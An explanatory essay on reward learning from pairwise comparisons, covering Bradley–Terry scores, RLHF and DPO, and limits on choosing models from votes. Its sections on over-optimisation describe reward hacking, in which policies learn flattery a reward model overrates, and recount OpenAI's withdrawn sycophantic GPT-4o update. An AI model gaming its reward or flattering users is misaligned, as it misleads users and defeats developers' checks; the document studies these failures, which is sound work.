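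In the earlier example, A beats B in 75% of trials, B beats C in 75% and A beats C in 90%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A wins 82.5% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 17.5%. The classifier's scores are 1.55, 0 and −1.55, while the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The gaps differ but the order is the same, because a better response is more likely to beat any given opponent and so wins more often on average. This argument only works if good and bad responses face similar opponents, because a good response compared only with excellent ones would get a mediocre score.

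*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) has a related result for data in which each winner is the best of N responses and each loser is an independent draw. The reward learned from such pairs ranks responses in the same order as the true reward.

### Twelve thousand runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, a fine-tuned version of each, and two sets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models, which they call golden, stood in for human annotators. A simulated annotator chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in golden reward and β sets the annotator's reliability. Six values of β gave error rates from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and a golden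 model scored the picks.

Overall, the classifiers picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry models did, with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when that share was below 10%.

This is surprising because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, since σ(βΔ) is its formula with every reward multiplied by β. The classifiers still did better on noisy labels, so using the right formula for the votes evidently doesn't guarantee the best choices when votes are limited. Human annotators might change the result in either direction, since their mistakes need not depend only on the difference in quality.

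In these runs, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality. Sun and colleagues attribute this to more correct labels. If rewards are Gaussian, annotators label 67% of random pairs correctly when the standard deviation is 1/β and 78% when it is twice as large. Mixing prompts has a similar effect because it increases the differences between responses. People may find these comparisons harder than simulated annotators, which only subtract one golden score from another, because a person may have no view on whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

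### A gamble the order can't settle

The order of responses is not enough when a choice involves chance. Suppose a user asks a language model for the dose of a medicine. The model can give a figure, which has a 0.8 probability of being right, or refer the user to a pharmacist. Most people would rank the correct figure first, the referral second and the wrong figure third.

Suppose the correct figure has utility 1 and the wrong figure has utility 0. Giving a figure has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If a referral has utility 0.9, the model should refer the user, and if it has utility 0.5, the model should give the figure. The three outcomes rank the same way in both cases, so their ranking isn't enough to determine which policy is better.

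Counting wins doesn't help, because annotators who check the figures will prefer them to referrals 80% of the time whether a referral is worth 0.9 or 0.5. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a similar counterexample, in which one AI policy always scores 0.85 and another scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the lower average but wins about 70% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it higher, and more data only reduces the statistical uncertainty in this wrong ranking.

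Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which error-free comparisons of outcomes don't reveal which action is better on average. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, since it then averages 0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, since it then averages −0.5. Someone who compares the outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases.

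The answers do differ if people judge the decision instead of its result. They will then prefer the better action even when it happened to end in a loss, so their choices show which action is better. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

In the medicine example, whether the order is enough depends partly on what the annotators know. Annotators who can check the figure are ranking outcomes, but those who know only that such figures are right 80% of the time are choosing between a gamble and a sure thing, so their choice directly shows what the model should do.

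### A test for sufficient data

As Skalse and colleagues noted, it doesn't matter which reward function is true if all those that fit the data lead to the same choice. They turn this into a test of whether data are sufficient for a decision. Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for the decision it leads to. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

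f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, because all reward functions with the same ranking have the same top response. It isn't enough for the medicine question, because utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 produce the same ranking as utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 but lead to a different decision.

Anything a developer computes from the ranking alone, including a reward model's scores, is the same for both sets of utilities, so a larger network or a better training method won't help distinguish them. But a decision may need much less than a full utility function. The medicine question depends only on whether a referral has a utility above or below 0.8, and a developer could find that out by asking someone to choose between the referral and the gamble.

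Skalse and colleagues apply the test to AI systems that act in several steps and earn a reward at each one. A judge compares two sequences of steps by their total reward. They ask what unlimited comparisons of this kind would fail to determine.

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, comparisons are not always enough to find the best policy. They never reveal the unit of reward, and in some environments they reveal little more than the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. In other environments they reveal more, because the judge compares the total rewards of sequences. For example, if a sequence with two small rewards beats a sequence with one large reward, the large reward must be less than the sum of the small ones. Comparisons of single responses involve no sums, so they reveal only an order.

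Now suppose the judge's mistakes follow Boltzmann noise, so the judge prefers the first sequence with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards and β is the judge's reliability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If β is known, comparisons of complete sequences determine the total rewards up to an added constant. If the judge also compares parts of sequences, the comparisons determine the exact reward of every step that can occur.

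Preferences over lotteries, in which each option is a probability distribution over sequences, determine the totals up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Either lottery preferences or Boltzmann comparisons are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data describe, but they may not be enough in an environment that works differently.

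### Why mistakes can be informative

A judge who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more than one who makes none. In the medicine example, suppose β is 4 and a referral is worth 0.9. People then choose the correct figure over the referral in σ(0.4) = 60% of comparisons, and the referral over the wrong figure in σ(3.6) = 97%. The log-odds of 0.4 and 3.6 put the referral nine tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so the model should refer the user. If a referral is worth 0.5 instead, both shares are 88%. A judge who never erred would produce shares of 100% whether the referral was worth 0.9 or 0.5.

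Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on having unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Unlimited data matter because the judge must compare each pair often enough for us to measure the rate of mistakes precisely. Suppose β is 40 and a referral is worth 0.9. The judge still picks the referral over the correct figure in about 2% of comparisons, but picks the wrong figure over the referral only about once in four quadrillion. No real data set would contain that second mistake, so nobody could measure the distance in value between the referral and the wrong figure.

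The form of the noise matters even with unlimited data. Suppose annotators press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, whatever the options are. The correct figure then beats the referral 90% of the time, and the referral beats the wrong figure 90% of the time, however much a referral is worth. We can recover the order of the three responses from these rates, but not the distances between them. A Bradley–Terry fit would still find two equal gaps and place the referral halfway, at 0.5. Anyone relying on that fit would choose to give the figure even if a referral were really worth 0.9.

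If the noise varies from pair to pair, because some differences are harder to notice than others, a fitted score can get even the order wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60% and B beats C in 88%, then with 100 votes on each pair A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Choosing the response with the highest score would then give the wrong one, however many votes were collected on each pair.

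Xing also proves that we cannot separate the quality of responses from people's attention and default habits using the votes alone. With suitable assumptions about attention and habits, any set of scores can fit the same votes. Assuming Boltzmann noise lets us infer the distances between scores only because it rules out these other explanations in advance.

The table applies the test for sufficient data to four decisions, including the trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum study.

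| Decision | Is a correct order of outcomes enough? | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of n responses to one prompt | Yes | Which response is at the top |
| Decide whether to generate another response | No | The expected improvement, and the cost of waiting on the same scale |
| Choose between a safe option and a gamble | Only if the safe option is better than every outcome of the gamble, or worse than every outcome | The probabilities, and how far the safe option lies between the outcomes; or a direct preference between the safe option and the gamble |
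| Accept a worse response on one prompt for a better one on another | No | The sizes of the loss and the gain on a common scale, or a direct preference between the two combinations |

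## What happens when a model is trained to raise a learned preference score?

Training a language model to raise a learned preference score changes the model so that it gives high-scoring responses more often, whereas best-of-n only picks among the responses an unchanged model writes. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF moves a model towards one response and away from another by an amount that depends on the gap between their scores, so the gaps must be right as well as the order. Best-of-n needs only the order.

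### From comparisons to a new policy

Developers start with a policy that can already follow instructions and have it write several responses to each prompt. People or AI judges compare these responses in pairs, and the developers fit a reward model to the results, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. According to Lambert, they most often train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting. A network that saw the same pairs many times could memorise the winners and keep widening the gap between their scores and the losers' scores.

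In the last step, the policy responds to new prompts and the reward model scores the responses. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person has to read these responses, so developers can use far more prompts than annotators could cover.

Raising the score without limit would produce a policy that gives only its top-scoring response, which might be unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give the usual objective. For one prompt, it amounts to

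J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and both sums run over all possible responses y. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. This β is unrelated to the earlier β, which stood for the annotators' reliability. Training maximises the average of J over all prompts.

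### The best policy under the penalty

A little algebra shows which policy maximises J. Merging the two sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantities π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities yet. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

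The term β ln Z is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a policy starts equally likely to give the longer answer about Paris, the one-word answer, or the answer Lyon, and the developer sets β to 0.5. The table shows the best policy for two sets of rewards.

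| Rewards for longer answer, "Paris", Lyon | Longer answer | "Paris" | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Both sets of rewards rank the responses in the same order, but training on them produces quite different models. Training with the rewards in the top row makes the correct one-word answer more common. With the rewards in the bottom row, that answer drops from 33% to 13%, and the wrong answer is more common than in the top row.

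The two cases diverge from the start of training. Algorithms such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. "Paris" scores 0.9 in the top row, above the initial average of 0.63, and 0.1 in the bottom row, below the initial average of 0.37.

### What the gaps do

Dividing one optimal probability by another removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

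Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt therefore doesn't change the outcome, so the comparisons don't need to determine that constant. But the scale of the rewards matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The order of the rewards determines the outcome by itself only when β is close to zero, because the top response then gets nearly all the probability regardless of the gaps between rewards.

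If the rewards are exact Bradley–Terry scores, the odds that A beats B in a vote are e^(r_A − r_B), and training multiplies the policy's odds of producing A rather than B by the voting odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes, so its odds are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, two responses that started out equally likely end up at 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, which means the policy produces A about 98% of the time that it produces one of the two.

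Errors in the distances between scores carry over to the policy in the same way. Annotators can barely tell the two arguments about drug interactions apart, so training hardly changes how often the policy gives either one.

The formula also assumes that the policy can improve on one prompt without affecting another, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose a change to the weights raises the reward by 2 on a medical prompt and lowers it by 1 on each of three requests for poems. The average reward falls, so training will tend to avoid the change, even though the comparisons provide no common scale for rewards on the two kinds of prompt.

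### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to skip the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and its probabilities show what that reward is, apart from a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so ln Z(x), which would be very hard to compute, cancels. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

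−ln σ( β ln(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − β ln(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) )

Developers minimise this loss directly on the comparisons. At the start, the policy π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

DPO has no explicit score, but how often each response wins still determines how far apart it places them. Suppose the longer answer beats "Paris" in 52.5% of comparisons, "Paris" beats "Lyon" in 71%, and the longer answer beats "Lyon" in 73%. Rewards of 1 for the longer answer, 0.9 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon" would produce these shares, and with β = 0.5 DPO produces the policy in the top row of the table. If the first two shares are swapped, it produces the policy in the bottom row.

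RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the data are unlimited and the networks can represent any reward or policy. In practice they differ, because RLHF scores new responses as the policy changes, while basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability may go to responses that no one has compared.

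Unanimous votes cause a further problem, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry gap is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling until the loser's probability reaches zero. This happens for any positive β, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. With RLHF, the penalty still has an effect because the reward model usually fits the votes imperfectly and learns a finite gap. Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss that is minimised at a fixed gap.

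Both methods are still in use. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes current practice as many rounds of training. In each round, a model writes new responses, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and developers train on the results using PPO, DPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best responses and trains the model to imitate them. Other methods change what information the comparisons provide, for example by recording how strong each preference is. Still others, such as Nash learning, don't use a single score.

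### When the score rises and quality falls

A learned reward only approximates what people want, and training a model to raise it also exploits its mistakes. Suppose 50% of a policy's responses are good, with a true quality of 1, 49% are poor, with a true quality of 0, and 1% are worthless flattery. The reward model scores the good and poor responses correctly but gives the flattery a score of 2. The table shows how the best policy changes as the developer relaxes the penalty.

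| β | Good responses | Flattery | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 71% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.002 |

The learned score rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks near β = 0.5 and then collapses. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It happens even though the reward model correctly orders 98% of the pairs that differ in quality when the responses come from the original policy.

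The size of the scoring error matters as well as the ranking. If the flattery scored 1.1 instead of 2, it would still rank first, but even at β = 0.1 the policy would give good responses 95% of the time. The flattery starts out so rare that a lead of 0.1 isn't enough to make it common.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

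With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about 150 responses. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given distance from the starting policy, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping training early.

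More recent reward models show the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds from a language model with 2 billion parameters, then used them for PPO and best-of-n, with n up to 405, on prompts from a different source than the training data. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to score the resulting responses.

When the reward model had also learned to generate text, gold scores rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. When it scored quality and length separately, gold scores rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO. So a reward model that works with one optimisation method can fail with another, and correcting for length alone was not enough to prevent the fall under PPO.

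Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict both pairwise choices and separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and it beat the alternatives under both methods. The separate ratings make it harder for a response to score well by excelling at one thing. However, the gold model in such experiments is also a network trained on preferences, so it could score the winning responses higher than people would.

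### Does accuracy on pairs predict the trained model?

Developers have to choose a reward model before training, and they can compare candidates by their accuracy on held-out pairs. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, found that accuracy on its benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. It was less useful for choosing a reward model for PPO training. Low accuracy was a warning sign, but once a reward model was reasonably accurate, higher scores no longer brought better policies. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's also did worse in training than their accuracy suggested.

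One reason is that training is slow when scores barely separate a policy's likely responses, as Razin and colleagues found. For example, if a policy almost always gives one of two responses, and these score 0.51 and 0.50, both scores are so close to the average that training barely changes the responses' probabilities. They measure the separation by the variance of the scores over the responses the policy currently gives. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

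A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between its scores can therefore train a policy better, at least for a while. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters included such cases. The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, because one that clearly separates a weak policy's responses might give a strong policy's responses similar scores.

Held-out pairs also come from policies that were not trained to raise the score being tested. Arena, the company that runs the chatbot arena, trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The ranking correlated with live votes at over 0.98, but developers had not trained those models to raise this reward model's score. If they had, the responses would have drifted towards whatever it overrates, and the past correlation would be weak evidence that it ranked them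 accurately.

AI judges have biases that training could exploit. Random errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias keeps rewarding the same kind of output. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta AI replaced sections of published computer-science papers with AI-written versions. AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Arena found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

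### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weights on these signals help determine how the model behaves. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users rate a single response with these buttons instead of comparing two, but developers can turn the ratings into a reward in much the same way as they do with comparisons.

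OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and gives no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

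An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a reply that corrects the user's mistake scores 1 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a reply that agrees with the user scores 0 and 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correction leads by 0.4. If β = 0.1 and the two replies start out equally likely, the best policy corrects the user 98% of the time. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the policy corrects the user 73% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the agreeing reply leads by 0.2 and the policy corrects the user 12% of the time.

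In this example, each signal's ranking of the two replies stays the same, but the amount of one signal the developer will give up for a unit of the other changes. That amount can't be determined from the rankings, so the developer has to choose it or measure it in some other way.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage data from these tests suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

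The A/B tests were a poor check on this failure because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, the bias raises both the training score and the test result, even though a user who acts on a flattering reply can end up worse off. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

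The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Arena's image models

Image generators have a similar problem, because a single preference score mixes how attractive a picture is with whether it shows what the user asked for. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) also object that Bradley–Terry image reward models are costly to train and hard to adapt, and that their criteria are hidden. A rubric states the criteria. For a prompt asking for three red apples beside a sign that reads OPEN, the criteria might be the number of apples, their colour and the spelling of the sign.

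In October 2026, Arena combined the two kinds of reward, using 5 million of its pairwise votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Arena, 2026) describes how it trained two existing image models, FLUX.2-dev (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4. Training first rewarded images that people were likely to prefer, that were faithful to the prompt and that met its constraints. The researchers then examined how the best resulting model was exploiting these rewards, designed new rewards to discourage this, and trained a second model with both the original and new rewards.

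The second stage was needed even though the first already used rubric rewards alongside the preference score. *Strong Reward Only* reports more generally that, for image models, optimising several rewards together does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Success depends heavily on how reliable the individual reward models are. Extra rewards can also target only the failures that someone has noticed, and further training may uncover others.

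During development, an AI judge compared images from the trained models with images from the originals on about 1,000 prompts. The finished models then went on Arena's public leaderboard, where people vote. Arena reports that FLUX.2-dev reached second place and Ideogram 4 passed every publicly listed open-source model. Ideogram 4 had already led the open-source models, so its result mainly shows that it improved on its earlier version.

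These rankings are better evidence than a rising reward score, because new people judged new images. But votes on the same platform supplied much of the training signal. If Arena's voters tend to overlook a misspelled sign in a beautiful picture, that habit affects both the reward and the leaderboard, and only a separate spelling check would reveal it.

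## Can comparisons of responses show which model is better?

Developers often train several versions of a model and can release only one. Their votes are about responses to single prompts, while the decision is about whole models, and each version usually does better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts:

| Prompt | Better model | What the improvement is worth |
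|---|---|---|
| A medical question | A, which avoids a dangerous error | 100 |
| A second prompt | B, which has better spelling | 0.2 |
| A third prompt | B, which has better style | 0.2 |

Counting wins selects B, by two prompts to one, but A has the higher total utility, by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. If avoiding the medical error were worth only 0.1, B would be the better model, but annotators would still record the same wins.

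### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best model from pairwise comparisons of responses alone. They assume a developer whose preferences over whole models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The algorithm receives comparisons that agree with those preferences, along with a set of feasible models, and chooses one model from the set. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the starting model, so the set serves the same purpose as a KL penalty. No algorithm chooses the best feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set, however many comparisons it receives. This result applies to RLHF, DPO and any other method that uses only the same data.

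The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug, model 2 writes the better poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about the drug question and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Both developers would make the same comparisons between responses, so the algorithm gets the same input and outputs the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they consider worse.

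Choosing at random doesn't help. If the algorithm outputs model 1 with probability p, it fails the first developer with probability 1 − p and the second with probability p, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

The two developers also agree about every gamble between responses to the same prompt. Both might rate a referral to a pharmacist as nine tenths of the way from the wrong dose to the right one, and still disagree about whether the dose prompt matters more than the poem prompt. So if annotators applied the method used to measure the distances between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam to one prompt at a time, the results would not distinguish between the two developers' views.

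### When comparisons are enough

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every case, but comparisons still settle the choice in many cases. If one model is better on some prompts and worse on none, it is the better model however much each prompt matters. Comparisons would also be enough if training could produce any model at all, because one model could then give the best response to every prompt. Conflicts arise because real training is more limited. The network uses the same weights for all prompts, and a limit on the total distance from the starting model means that moving further on one prompt leaves less room to move on others.

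Knowing roughly how much the stakes vary also helps. Suppose the largest improvement on any prompt is worth at most R times the smallest. Then a model that wins more than R/(R + 1) of the prompts is certainly better, even if all its wins are as small as possible and all its losses as large as possible. If R is 2, winning more than two thirds of the prompts is enough. In the three-prompt example R is 500, so a model would have to win more than 99.8% of prompts for the count alone to show that it is better.

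An algorithm that isn't guaranteed to choose the better model can still do so most of the time. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to choose between whole models that differed on only three prompts. DPO, using only the annotators' choices on each prompt, favoured the model they preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases. With so few prompts, one model may often have won all three, which would make the choice easy.

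Since the theorem concerns a single developer, the problem arises even when nobody disagrees about anything.

### A utility function for whole models

Whitfill and Slocum also describe what a developer would need to know. They prove that preferences over models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some function r makes the following sum a utility function for models:

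U(π) = Σ_x Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

For each prompt x, the inner sum is the expected utility of the model's response. The outer sum adds these up over all prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum get this result from the economics of decisions under uncertainty, where an "act" assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world, as a bet on the weather does. Prompts correspond to states, responses to outcomes, and models to acts. They drop the assumption, common in economics, that an outcome is equally valuable in every state, because "Paris" is a good answer to one question and useless for most others.

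A short argument shows why the utilities add up. Take a model π, a baseline model π₀ and n prompts. Build n hybrids, each of which uses π on one prompt and π₀ on all the others. An equal mixture of the hybrids follows π with probability 1/n on every prompt and π₀ the rest of the time. Mixing π and π₀ directly, in the ratio 1 to n − 1, produces the same behaviour. Under the axioms, the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, so

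(1/n) Σ_x U(hybrid_x) = (1/n) U(π) + ((n − 1)/n) U(π₀)

Multiplying by n and rearranging gives

U(π) − U(π₀) = Σ_x [U(hybrid_x) − U(π₀)]

The gain from switching to π is therefore the sum of the gains from switching on one prompt at a time.

This rules out some preferences a developer might reasonably have. Suppose one model always makes a serious error on the first of two prompts and never on the second, while another makes the same error half the time on each. Both average one error over the two prompts. If an error is equally bad on either prompt, the sum gives the models the same utility. But a developer who mainly fears a first scandal would prefer the second model, which makes no error on either prompt a quarter of the time if its errors on the two prompts are independent. This developer's preferences violate independence, and no sum over prompts represents them.

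### One unit for all prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's last theorem shows how much freedom there is in choosing r. Two functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constant b(x) for each prompt. As with gambles over holidays, two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a multiplier and an added constant. Changing a model's response to one prompt changes only that prompt's part of the sum, so whatever remains after the multiplication can depend on the prompt but not on the response.

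Each prompt can have its own zero point, because adding 50 to the utility of every response to the medical question adds 50 to the utility of every model and leaves their order unchanged. But the multiplier has to be the same for all prompts. If we divide only the medical utilities by 1,000, avoiding the dangerous error is worth 0.1 and model B becomes the better choice, even though no preference between two answers to the medical question has changed.

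Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine the multiplier that converts one prompt's unit of utility into another's. Even if annotators answered every possible question about gambles between such responses, each prompt would have its own arbitrary unit. With 1,000 prompts, the developer would still lack the 999 multipliers needed to convert the other units into the first prompt's unit.

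*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry votes do not determine the zero points either, but this does not prevent a comparison, because these constants cancel when two models answer the same prompts.

The function r also combines how often a prompt occurs with how much it matters each time. An improvement worth 10 on 1% of prompts adds as much as an improvement worth 1 on 10% of them. The economist Drèze analyses the same ambiguity in decisions under uncertainty. In his example, a sailor is crossing the Atlantic, and a storm may damage the boat or break its mast. The sailor's choices between bets reveal only the products of the probabilities and the utility scales. To separate the two, Drèze looks at choices made when the probabilities change, such as when the sailor takes on extra crew or hears a new weather forecast.

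A developer choosing a model for its current users needs only the products of importance and frequency. But if the model will move from a general chatbot to a hospital, where medical questions are far more common, the developer has to separate the two. The developer can do this more easily than the sailor, because usage logs record how often each kind of prompt occurs.

### Trade-offs in a training run

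To see whether training makes such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss after training than before. A higher loss means training had shifted the model towards the rejected response, relative to the preferred one. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO trades some prompts off against others without any information about which trade-offs people want.

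The figure shows that a falling average loss can hide many prompts on which the loss rises. It doesn't show how many of these increases were trade-offs for improvements on other prompts. In some pairs, the annotator may have picked the worse response, in which case a higher loss is an improvement. On others, the model may have generalised badly. A higher loss on two stored responses also doesn't prove that the model now writes worse ones. With only 100 comparisons, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points in either direction.

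### Can choice frequencies supply the unit?

The impossibility theorem applies when the data record only which response is better. Real votes vary, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this variation to produce gaps between scores. These gaps have the same unit on every prompt: a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the votes. If annotators' mistakes follow Boltzmann noise and annotators are equally reliable on every prompt, enough votes would provide the common scale that is missing in the theorem's setting.

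Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often a response wins can be a very poor measure of how much the improvement matters. In one of their examples, two responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. The better response wins nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Thurstone's correlated errors explain the spelling case, but the votes don't show which pairs have correlated errors.

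Differences in annotators' knowledge can also distort the scale. Suppose a developer values a better answer about a drug at 3 and a better poem at 1. Its annotators know little about drugs, so their reliability β is 0.2 on the drug question and 1 on the poem. The better drug answer then wins σ(0.2 × 3) = 65% of the votes, and the better poem wins σ(1) = 73%. A second developer might value the same improvements at 0.6 and 1 and have annotators with a β of 1 on both prompts. The votes would be the same, but the first developer should choose the model with the better drug answer and the second should choose the model with the better poem.

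So the impossibility proof also works for vote frequencies, unless the developer knows how reliable annotators are on each prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum's other objection is that most pairs in real data get only one vote, so there is no way to measure how often people prefer one response to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank* that reward models learn something about preference strength anyway. A network that gives similar responses similar scores in effect pools the single votes on many similar pairs, which also keeps it from making every difference in scores enormous.

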